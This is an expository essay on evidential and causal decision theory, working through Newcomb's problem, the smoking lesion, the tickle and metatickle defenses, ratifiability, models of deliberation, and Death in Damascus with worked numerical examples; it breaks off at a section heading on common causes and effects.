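# Hidden influences on one's own choice in evidential decision theory

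## Evidential decision theory and the inputs to a decision

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, or equivalently, the act that would be the best news. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only an act's effects and ignores what the act merely indicates. The classic statement of EDT is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed versions of CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely because of a few cases in which Jeffrey's rule seemed to lead to bad choices.

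The two theories agree about most everyday choices. They can disagree when an act is evidence about something it does not cause, which often happens because the act is also evidence about the agent. A choice depends on the agent's observations, beliefs and desires, the state of the agent's brain, and the procedure that turns all of these into an act. Together, these are the inputs to the decision, Z. The agent knows some of them by observation or introspection (the known inputs, O) and does not know the rest (the hidden inputs, H). Because the act depends on the hidden inputs, it can be evidence about them and about anything else they affect. Philosophers have disputed since the 1980s how an evidential agent should treat such evidence.

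### Expected utility

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

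EDT uses conditional probabilities, which can differ from one act to the other. When a student considers studying, the weight on passing is P(pass | study), the probability that she passes and studies divided by the probability that she studies. If she ignored the difference in probabilities between acts, she could wrongly conclude that studying is a waste of time, because she will either pass or fail and would rather have had fun in both cases.

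This makes no use of causation, which Schwarz counts as an advantage because philosophers understand probability much better than causation. Leaving causation out does no harm in the exam case, because studying raises the probability of passing by helping the student to pass. But one event can raise the probability of another without influencing it. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second. Gibbard and Harper accordingly distinguished an act's *value*, which is how welcome the news of it would be, from its *utility*, which is how well it serves the agent's goals. EDT maximises value and CDT maximises utility.

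### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case in which the two quantities differ, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

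Say that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT then works out as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So an evidential agent prefers one box by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

A causal agent starts from the fact that the million is already either in the box or not. Let q be the probability, before any thought about the choice, that it is there. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, which decision theorists call dominance.

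Lewis thought that EDT failed here because it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply, in Schwarz's comparison, that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On their view, the one-boxers had a better pair of options and chose the worse of the two. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and the rest gave another answer or none.

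In Schwarz's version, the predictor scanned the agent's brain the night before the choice. The choice is evidence about the money because both depend on the state of that brain. That state is a hidden input to the choice, since the agent cannot read it as the predictor did.

### The smoking lesion

Many people who favor EDT in Newcomb's problem stop favoring it in the next case. Suppose a lesion (a gene, in some versions) causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smoking does not cause cancer, and the lesion explains the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. An agent is deciding whether to smoke. She would enjoy smoking, but she would hate having cancer much more.

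Tobacco companies really did promote a common genetic cause of smoking and cancer as an alternative explanation of the cancer statistics. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) records that by the early 1980s "Fisher's smoking gene problem" had become one of the standard counterexamples to Jeffrey's rule. Reuben Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls it Big Tobacco's Dream. Everitt and his co-authors find the example confusing now that everyone knows smoking does cause cancer. In their replacement, a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and also makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to stroke a kitten.

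Every version has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is evidence of the lesion and hence of cancer, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining has no effect on whether one has the lesion. Most readers side with CDT here. It seems pointless to give up a pleasure to avoid *learning* that one is probably ill.

Some defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker can feel the urge through which the lesion works, so giving in to it gives her no further evidence. Some critics think the case is ill-posed as usually told. The example remains usable for now with Stern's proviso that EDT recommends abstaining only if the correlation between smoking and cancer persists given everything the agent knows. In the version used here, it does persist. Whatever the agent can feel or observe already belongs to O, and the lesion belongs to H.

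### Causal diagrams, screening off and do(X)

Causal diagrams let us state exactly where the two theories differ. A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. For example, low air pressure causes storms and also changes a barometer's reading, so the diagram has one arrow from pressure to storm and another from pressure to barometer reading. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, so pressure is the parent of the barometer reading.

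A variable screens off one thing from another if, for someone who knows the variable's value, the first thing gives no further evidence about the second. In Stern's example, sales of sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together, but someone who already knows how hot the day was learns nothing more about ice cream sales from sunscreen sales.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the expression do(X) to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Seeing a barometer's needle drop makes a storm more probable, but pushing the needle down by hand, written do(needle low), doesn't change the chance of a storm. Pearl explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) that do(X) corresponds to deleting every arrow that points into X in the causal diagram and leaving the others in place. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), he argues that a rational agent should compute expected utility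 with do(X = x) because plain conditioning leads to absurdities, such as patients avoiding the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill.

In the causal graph of the smoking lesion problem, arrows run from the lesion to both smoking and cancer. Everitt and his co-authors write such a case as a product of three factors: the probability of the hidden state, the probability of the act given that state, and the probability of the outcome given both. Conditioning on the act uses all three, while the do-operator removes the second, which is the only factor that represents the hidden state's influence on the act.

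The deletion makes no difference if one conditions on *all* the parents of X, because observing X and setting X then yield the same probabilities for everything else. This property is due to Pearl and appears as a lemma in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014). In the barometer case, the reading is evidence about the storm only because it is evidence about the pressure, so to someone who already knows the pressure, it makes no difference whether the needle fell or somebody pushed it. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) notes that a scientist who can measure the parents can work out the effect of an intervention from passive observation alone.

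The parents of a decision are among its inputs, so an agent that knew all of Z and still gave each option nonzero probability would get the same recommendation from EDT and CDT. Once the agent knew the inputs, its act would provide no further evidence about the lesion, the brain state or the predictor's forecast. This is a strong result for anyone defending EDT against the smoking lesion, but real agents rarely meet the condition it depends on.

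### Two ways to weight a hidden input

Let x be an act, o the values of the known inputs, and h a possible value of the hidden ones. Write E[U | x, o, h] for the expected utility of doing x when the inputs have those values. An agent that does not know h has to average over its possible values, and there are two candidates for the weights. (The sign Σₕ means "add up over every h".)

EDT: Σₕ P(h | x, o) × E[U | x, o, h]

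Cutting the link: Σₕ P(h | o) × E[U | x, o, h]

The two lines have the same second factor and differ only in the weights. EDT weights each hidden value by its probability given what the agent knows *and* the act under consideration. The other formula uses the probability given only what the agent knows, so the act under consideration doesn't change the probabilities of its hidden inputs.

Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two weights can be:

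P(h | x, o) = P(h | o) × P(x | h, o) / P(x | o)

The fraction is the probability of the act for agents with that hidden value, divided by its overall probability. If the lesion makes smoking two and a half times as common as in the general population, an EDT agent multiplies the probability of the lesion by two and a half when it considers smoking. If every hidden value makes the act equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the formulas agree. They also agree when the agent knows H, because one value of h then has probability 1 whatever the agent does.

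CDT handles such a case by cutting the link. Everitt and his co-authors give the same two formulas in simpler notation and call them EDT and CDT. Skyrms and Lewis had reached the same form without do(X). Both divide the world into hypotheses about matters outside the agent's influence, evaluate the act under each hypothesis, and average the results using weights that do not depend on the act. Their hypotheses cover more than the inputs to the decision, such as the contents of the opaque box, but the weights work the same way.

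Causal theorists defend their weights by arguing that an act under the agent's control should not change her beliefs about things the act cannot affect. Evidential theorists reply that if people with the lesion smoke more often than people without it, then smoking is evidence of the lesion, and an agent who declines to use it is ignoring evidence. As a claim about belief, the evidential argument seems right whichever theory one accepts, since someone who has just smoked should raise her estimate that she has the lesion. It remains open whether that estimate belongs in the comparison of options while she is still deciding.

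Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that evidential and causal decision theorists do not disagree about rationality. On their proposal, as Schwarz explains it, everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and the dispute is about whether the agent's acts count as interventions. In a drug trial, people in the treatment group take the drug because the experimenters pay them to, so their taking it is no evidence of how much they care about their health. An agent that sees its own choice as an intervention can likewise condition on the choice, learn nothing about the lesion, and arrive at the causal answer. Stern builds his version of CDT on the same idea. The proposal is elegant, but an agent with hidden inputs cannot learn from it whether its own choice is an intervention. To treat smoking as one, the agent would have to believe that the lesion did not influence this particular choice,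 and nothing in the story supports that belief.

### The lesion in numbers

Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. The agent has no special information about itself, so its own probabilities match these frequencies.

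Of a hundred such people, 20 have the lesion, and 16 of them smoke. Of the other 80, 16 also smoke. Half of the 32 smokers therefore have the lesion, compared with 4 of the 68 abstainers, or about 6%. Conditional on smoking, an EDT agent puts the probability of cancer at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the value of smoking is 10 − 50 = −40. Conditional on abstaining, the probability of cancer is about 0.147 and the value is about −14.7, so EDT recommends abstaining.

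An agent that treats its choice as independent of the lesion gives the lesion a 20% probability whether it smokes or abstains. The probability of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in both cases. Smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 26 = −16 and abstaining has one of −26, so the recommendation is to smoke.

If a scan shows the agent that the lesion is present, smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining is worth −90. If the scan shows that the lesion is absent, smoking is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and abstaining is worth −10. Both formulas give these four values.

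| How the agent treats the lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with EDT's weights | −40 | −14.7 | Abstain |
| Hidden, with the link cut | −16 | −26 | Smoke |
| Known to be present | −80 | −90 | Smoke |
| Known to be absent | 0 | −10 | Smoke |

Abstaining has the higher value in the first row, but smoking has the higher value in each of the last two. These rows are consistent because EDT's value for each act is a weighted average of the two values below it in the same column, and the weights differ between the acts. Smoking gets −40, halfway between −80 and 0, because half of all smokers have the lesion. Abstaining gets −14.7, close to the −10 of a healthy abstainer, because nearly all abstainers are healthy. An act can be ten points better in each case and still have the worse average, if choosing it makes the bad case more probable.

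### Advice from someone who knows

An evidential agent can work out in advance that it would smoke if the scan showed a lesion and also if the scan showed none. Newcomb's problem is similar. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that when both boxes are transparent, EDT agrees with CDT and takes both, because the choice then gives the agent no evidence about the money.

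Nozick saw that this could serve as an argument for two-boxing, and Schwarz illustrates it with a friend who helped fill the boxes. The friend knows what is inside and has agreed to signal which choice would serve the agent better. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent doesn't need to see the signal, or even to have such a friend. *Egan and Agents* develops this idea into a general test for an evidential agent. The agent finds a feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with the acts without causally depending on them, then holds that feature fixed as a hypothesis. The paper argues that in Newcomb cases this test shows EDT's advice to be misleading.

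Oddly, EDT can also recommend turning down free information. Suppose the agent is offered its scan for free, and accepting is no evidence about the lesion either way. The agent foresees that it will smoke whatever the result, so accepting is worth 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 0 = −16. Refusing the scan and abstaining is worth −14.7, so the agent refuses. The sums are larger in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms observed that an evidential agent would pay to stop anyone from showing it the contents of the opaque box. With the 99% predictor, it would pay $100,000, since it would still expect to end up with $890,000, compared with $11,000 if it looks and then takes both boxes.

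These are serious problems, but they do not prove that the agent has miscalculated. The student who skipped her revision also reasoned case by case. She preferred to have fun whether she was going to pass or fail, and concluded that she should not study. This was a mistake because her choice was relevant to whether she would pass. Schwarz remarks that causal and evidential theorists accuse each other of a mistake like hers. For a causal theorist, the comparison fails because studying helps to cause a pass, whereas smoking does not help to cause the lesion. An evidential theorist cannot give that answer without relying on the notion of cause, which her theory was meant to avoid. She can say that the agent would ignore the link if it knew the value of the hidden input, but the agent does not know it. The question is then whether an EDT agent that does not know the value may reason as if it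 did, given that smoking is better whatever the value is.

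## The tickle defense: can an agent know what moves it to act?

In the early 1980s, defenders of EDT had an answer to the smoking lesion that left Jeffrey's rule unchanged. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which they feel before they decide. An agent who notices the urge already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it, so she may as well enjoy the cigarette. Philosophers call such a sign a "tickle". Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the word with an agent whose left little finger tickles exactly when the predictor in Newcomb's problem has put the million in the box. This agent knows whether the million is there, so she takes both boxes even if she follows EDT.

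A tickle doesn't have to be that reliable. In the earlier example, 20% of people had the lesion, and 80% of them smoked, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Seven in eight people with the urge smoke, as do one in eight people without it, which gives the same smoking rates as before. An agent who feels the urge should put the probability of the lesion at about 69% whether she smokes or abstains, because among people with the urge, the lesion makes no difference to who smokes. Smoking is then worth −55.4 and abstaining −65.4. If she feels no urge, the probability of the lesion is about 3%, and the values are −2.2 and −12.2. In both cases, EDT favors smoking by ten points, as CDT does.

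This agent never finds out whether she has the lesion. She only has to know about her urge, the last step by which the lesion affects her act. Because the urge is now among the known inputs (O) instead of the hidden ones (H), her act is no longer evidence about the lesion, even though the lesion is still in H.

### Eells's general version

The simple defense fails if the lesion works without a noticeable urge. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can always go on her own beliefs and desires instead. The common cause, whatever it is, can lead her to act, he thought, only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A proposition that describes those beliefs and desires is a *metatickle*.

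*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the reasoning in terms of probabilities. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state the agent cares about (such as cancer), and T the metatickle.

1. Once T fixes the agent's beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no further difference to the act: P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. The agent knows T, so its probability is 1, and for her P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
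3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act was evidence about S only through C, so P(S | A, T) = P(S | T).

By the last step, EDT gives S the same weight whichever act the agent considers, as CDT does. To get there, Eells needs four assumptions. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists the first, second and fourth of these, and Khan reports the third:

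1. A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows this.
2. She is aware, or aware enough, of all of these.
3. The common cause does not affect the rule by which she turns beliefs and desires into a choice.
4. If she sometimes fails to carry out her choices, her slips are not correlated with the state in a way that restores the link.

This is much less than full knowledge of Z. The agent need not know about the lesion, her upbringing or the state of her neurons, provided they influence her act only through things she does know. But those known things must include the strengths of her beliefs and desires, and the common cause must not affect her decision rule.

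### Agents who misread themselves

In 1981 Lewis agreed that the argument shows "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of choice should also serve people who are only partly rational. He had in mind people whose choices respond to something besides their beliefs and desires, and people who can't quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also attacked the defense in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983).

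Suppose the person in the lesion example can't read her own desires perfectly. She is right 95% of the time about whether she has the urge, and her errors don't depend on the lesion or on what she then does. She now seems to feel the urge. If she smokes, she almost certainly has it, and the probability of the lesion is 68%. If she abstains, there is about an even chance that she misread herself, and the probability of the lesion is only 35%. Smoking has an expected value of −54.3 and abstaining −38.1, so EDT recommends abstaining after all. If she is right 99% of the time, the values are −55.2 and −56.5, so EDT recommends smoking. CDT recommends smoking however inaccurate she is.

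Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too, since a causal agent has to work out which causal relations matter to her choice. He also argues that philosophers should compare the best version of each theory, and treat whether a given person can carry it out as a separate question. He borrows another point from Stalnaker, who doubted that anyone could act on beliefs without some access to them. If beliefs can be unconscious, then beliefs about beliefs can be unconscious as well.

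These replies seem reasonable as part of a comparison between two theories, but they don't help the woman who is right 95% of the time. She may understand the causes of cancer perfectly and still abstain, just because she is slightly unsure of her own urges. Unconscious access would help her only if it changed the probabilities she calculates with. Otherwise, the urge is still partly hidden when she decides. Lewis was asking what she should do with the self-knowledge she has, but the tickle defense works only if she gets more.

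### Causes that bypass beliefs and desires

Some causes might change the decision rule itself. Eells set them aside because he assumed the agent believes that whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, is far more powerful than the common cause (Khan quotes this reason in a note). This assumption is plausible for a lesion that produces cravings, but less so in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor scanned the agent's brain and may have learned how she reasons as well as what she wants.

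An agent who knows her own decision rule can treat it as one more tickle. If a lesion drew people towards causal decision theory, an evidentialist could take her commitment to her own theory as evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and her choice to smoke would add no evidence that she does. But she can know which rule she follows without knowing how she will apply it. A lesion could affect how long she thinks before acting, or which considerations occur to her, and this influence would remain in H.

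Other causes interfere after the choice. Bas van Fraassen devised a case of this kind from the prisoner's dilemma, and Armendt uses it against Eells. Two prisoners in separate cells can each rat on the other or stay silent. Each does better by ratting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both rat. In the twin version, the prisoners are so alike that each regards his own choice as evidence of the other's. The metatickle removes this evidence. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about his twin from his choice, so he rats. Van Fraassen then added that either prisoner might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that the prisoners tend to slip together.

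Suppose that both prisoners decide to rat, but in 10% of cases some shared disturbance makes both stay silent. Perfect knowledge of his own mind doesn't help the first prisoner, because the disturbance is not part of his mind. His silence would still be a sure sign of his twin's silence. Silence is therefore the better act by Jeffrey's rule, and the original problem returns.

Eells and Elliott Sober responded in 1986 that a rational agent should take the direction of her slips to be random with respect to the outcome. Armendt's version of this condition, which he calls *symmetric fallibility*, is that in each state of the world, a slip from one act to the other is as probable as a slip the other way. In the example, all the slips are from ratting to silence. Eells and Sober thought that an agent who expects something to force her act to match the state, whatever she decides, does not face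 a problem that calls for rational choice. They added that a theory of rational choice applies less as the asymmetry grows, so EDT fails only to the extent that it should not be used.

Armendt answers that deliberation becomes pointless only in the extreme case, where the agent will perform the same act whatever she decides. In the example, the prisoner's decision still determines his act nine times out of ten, which seems enough to make thinking worthwhile. Armendt also points out that even if the relevance of rational choice theory did come in degrees, EDT would still fail in problems where the theory was considerably relevant. He seems right about this. An evidential theorist might do better to evaluate decisions instead of acts, because deliberation settles only the decision, and Eells's first two assumptions are enough to make the decision irrelevant to what the other prisoner does.

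### Ratifiable choice

Jeffrey's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't require the agent to know why she is inclined to act as she is. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she knows what she has decided. As Khan explains the proposal, she should maximize news value as she expects to estimate it after making the decision, not as she estimates it now. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best from that later point of view.

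In the original lesion example, without the urge, an agent who has decided to smoke gives the lesion a probability of 50%, and one who has decided to abstain gives it about 6%. If the decision provides all the evidence about the lesion, so that acting on it or failing to do so adds none, the values are as follows.

| The agent has decided to | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
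| Smoke | −40 | −50 |
| Abstain | −4.7 | −14.7 |

Someone who has decided to smoke still prefers to smoke. Someone who has decided to abstain would also rather smoke, since she is now fairly confident that she is healthy and a cigarette would not change that, so smoking is the only ratifiable choice. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice for the same reason. An agent who has decided to take one box is 99% sure of getting the million and would rather take the other thousand too, while an agent who has decided to take both boxes still prefers both.

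The decision plays the part of the tickle here. It comes after every hidden input and before the act, so it can screen off the act even for an agent with no idea what moved her. Jeffrey's proposal therefore requires less self-knowledge than Eells's, but it faces an objection that Eells's does not. The agent already has her urge when she deliberates, but she has yet to make her decision, so she can compare possible decisions by their news value, just as she compared acts. Deciding to smoke has a news value of −40, and deciding to abstain has a news value of −14.7. To recommend smoking, Jeffrey must compare the values within each row of the table, but an evidential agent who is still choosing between the rows has no obvious reason to limit herself to that comparison.

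Van Fraassen's case is a problem for Jeffrey as well, because there the act is evidence even to someone who knows the decision. And ratifiability does not always bring the two theories together. Armendt discusses an example from Eells and Harper in which an agent chooses among A, B and C after a highly accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C. The utilities are:

| | C predicted | C not predicted |
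|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

B is the only ratifiable choice. An agent who has decided on A expects that the predictor did not forecast C, and would rather have B. An agent who has decided on C expects that the predictor did forecast C, and would rather have A. But plain EDT recommends C, because C almost certainly brings 4, while B brings about 3 and A about 1. CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's probability, before choosing, that the predictor had forecast C, and it is also C if that probability is between a third and a half. The two theories then agree, but they would no longer agree if the choice had to be ratifiable.

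Eells and Harper thought B was the correct answer and that CDT needs something extra to reach it. Armendt thinks CDT is right as it stands. On his view, an agent would stay happy with a ratifiable choice, but that does not make the choice correct.

### Deliberation as a process in time

Eells and Jeffrey relied on what the agent knows about herself when she acts, but neither had explained in much detail how she comes to know it. Huttegger considers this the most serious gap in their argument. If the metatickle describes the beliefs and desires that the agent starts with, it may be out of date by the time she acts. If it describes the ones she ends with, she can't use it until she has finished deliberating. Eells replied in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984) with an account of deliberation as a sequence of steps, and Skyrms had been developing another. On both accounts,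 the agent calculates, notices which way she is leaning, treats this as new evidence, and calculates again.

One cycle in Newcomb's problem might go like this, with a 99% accurate predictor:

1. The agent starts undecided, with a probability of 50% that she will take both boxes. She gives the million a probability of 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both.
2. As before, she values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000.
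3. She notices that she now favors one box, and lowers her probability of taking both to, say, 20%.
4. She reflects that the predictor probably saw this inclination too. The million is now fairly likely to be there even if she ends up taking both boxes. Say that its probability becomes 90% with one box and 40% with both.
5. She calculates again. One box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $401,000.

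One-boxing is still ahead, but its lead has fallen from $979,000 to $499,000. The lead may keep shrinking if she keeps learning about her inclinations. Two-boxing becomes the better choice when the gap between the two probabilities in step 4 falls below 0.001, because a sure $1,000 is worth the same as an extra 0.1% chance of $1,000,000.

The tickle defense depends entirely on step 4. An agent who skipped it would learn which act she was likely to perform without learning anything about her reasons. Her conditional probabilities would stay at 99% and 1%, and she would almost always take one box.

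Skyrms included a version of this step and found that the defense still failed. He assumed that the act with the higher current value always gains probability. He also assumed that the gap between the conditional probabilities shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, because she then knows her own mind. If she starts undecided, the gap is wide, so she moves towards taking one box. The gap narrows as she grows more certain, and just before she reaches certainty it falls to 0.001, where the two acts are equally good and she stops. If she became any surer, taking both boxes would look better and she would move back, and if she became less sure, the gap would widen and she would move towards one box again.

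The size of her remaining doubt depends on how the gap shrinks. If x is her probability of taking both boxes, the gap might be 3.92 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.98 when she is evenly undecided. In that case, x stops changing at about 1 in 3,900. Skyrms described an agent in this state as almost sure about one box "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she was nearly certain of it at the start. CDT rules out one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

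Eells responded that an agent who feels some urgency to act will avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, which represents everything an agent cares about in her utilities, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that impatience alone would favor two boxes, and it is hard to see why it would, since someone in a hurry who is 99.97% inclined towards one box would presumably take one box.

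In *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Jordan Howard Sobel objected that this kind of deliberation would not always settle on the right act, even if it always removed the misleading evidence.

### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that the better-looking act gains probability, but changes his assumption about the gap between the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box and its probability given that she takes both. Skyrms tied this gap to how certain the agent is about her act. Huttegger lets it shrink as deliberation goes on, whether or not she is close to a decision. His model tracks both conditional probabilities over time, along with the probability that she will take both boxes. The higher conditional probability falls and the lower one rises until they meet, and after that they stay equal.

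Suppose the gap starts at 0.98 and halves in every round. After nine rounds it is about 0.002, and the agent is still moving towards one-boxing. After ten rounds it is below 0.001, and she starts moving towards two-boxing. In Skyrms's model, her growing doubt about one-boxing would reopen the gap, but here nothing does. Two-boxing stays ahead for the rest of her deliberation, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from practically any starting point, and that the exact speeds don't matter as long as the gap closes.

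Huttegger can also explain what went wrong for the agent who got stuck. She stopped deliberating because her options had the same value, although her act was still evidence about the million. Huttegger thinks she had more to learn by examining her own attitudes and no reason to stop. Her state is also fragile, because she would move on towards taking two boxes if her act became slightly weaker evidence about the million.

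Conditional probabilities are undefined for an act that has probability zero, so Huttegger fills them in from nearby cases where the probability is small. In the simplest version of his model, the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, and the agent ends up thinking the opaque box is as likely as not to contain the million. He calls this result an artifact and removes it by letting the two probabilities vary separately. With one further assumption, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

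A larger worry is that Huttegger assumes the gap will close, rather than deriving this from any particular thing the agent learns about herself. His reason is that deliberation tends to produce information about one's own attitudes, but this is close to what Eells set out to prove. Huttegger does answer Skyrms by showing that if introspection can remove the link between act and state, the agent won't get stuck before that happens. But his model gives little support to the idea that introspection can remove the link.

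### Death in Damascus

Even when the link does disappear, EDT and CDT may disagree. Khan tests Huttegger's model on Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper. Death has an appointment tomorrow with a woman called Tereza, in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

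| Tereza's choice | Value if Death goes to Damascus | Value if Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Neither act dominates the other. If Death's predictions are nearly perfect, plain EDT recommends staying in Damascus, because Tereza will probably die in either city and might as well save the cost of the journey. CDT has no stable recommendation, because the more she leans towards one city, the more likely Death is to be there and the better the other city looks. Some causal theorists advise her to use a chance device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability a little under one half.

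Let p be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and q the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so the two are equal when p + q = 0.9. Khan thinks it most natural for p and q to move towards each other at the same speed, because both reflect Death's reliability and there is no reason to favour either. But then their sum never changes. If it starts above 0.9, she ends up certain to stay, and if it starts below 0.9, she ends up certain to flee.

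With p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, for example, the sum is 1, and both probabilities settle at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays, as plain EDT recommended before she deliberated. Under Khan's assumption, deliberation removes the evidence but never changes which act is better. The comparison here depends on the sum of the conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on their difference, so making them equal there is bound to change the answer.

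Khan finds that Tereza could still reach the causal theorists' mixed choice, but only if p and q moved at different speeds and met at exactly the right moment. She calls this agreement forced. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, had already argued that ideal evidential and causal agents who attend to their metatickles would still act differently in some Newcomb problems where no act is dominant. So self-knowledge can remove the misleading evidence, as Eells wanted, and the two theories can still give different advice.

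### Evidence that introspection can't reach

Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not close the gap. It may cycle without producing information. More importantly, the agent may believe that the predictor knows things about how she makes decisions that she can't find out by thinking. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in that belief, but he claims that an agent who holds it does not regard herself as acting with *integrity*, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He considers choices made with integrity the most natural setting for decision theory.

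Frank Ramsey had made the stronger claim that a person's present choice is never evidence, for her at that moment, about anything in the past. If he was right, hidden inputs would be no problem, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes even to an agent who didn't introspect. Huttegger, by contrast, accepts that an agent without integrity may find her own act informative about the past, and may take only one box as a result.

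Huttegger adds that an agent has a problem whichever theory she follows if she suspects that something besides her reasons is moving her. In his view, a causal agent with this suspicion may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. But she at least knows what to choose, whereas an evidential agent has to estimate how much evidence her act still provides after introspection.

The payoffs determine how much evidence of the lesion smoking can provide before EDT recommends against it. In the smoking example, the lesion raises the probability of cancer by 0.8, which lowers expected utility by 80 points, and smoking adds 10. EDT therefore recommends smoking as long as the lesion is less than 12.5 percentage points more probable if she smokes than if she abstains. The difference was 44 percentage points before she knew anything about her urges. Knowing them would have to remove a little over 70% of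 that difference for EDT to recommend smoking, and a fairly perceptive smoker might know them well enough.

For EDT to recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent's introspection must reduce the difference between her probability of getting the million if she takes one box and if she takes both from 98 percentage points to less than a tenth of one point. Suppose that after she accounts for everything she can learn about herself by thinking, the predictor is still right 51% of the time, whichever choice she makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of $510,000 and taking both has an expected value of $491,000, so EDT still recommends one box. A predictor that has scanned her brain therefore needs only a very small advantage over her introspection for EDT to recommend one box.

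## Which variables are relevant: other people's choices and one's own

According to the tickle defense, an agent should take account of everything she can learn about herself before she treats her act as evidence. Statisticians have a similar problem when they study other people's choices, but they shouldn't condition on everything, because adjusting for some variables removes a misleading correlation and adjusting for others creates one. To know which variables to adjust for, a statistician has to know something about what causes what. Some critics therefore think that EDT, which makes no use of causation, can't handle even an ordinary medical decision with no lesions or predictors in it.

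### Common causes and common effects

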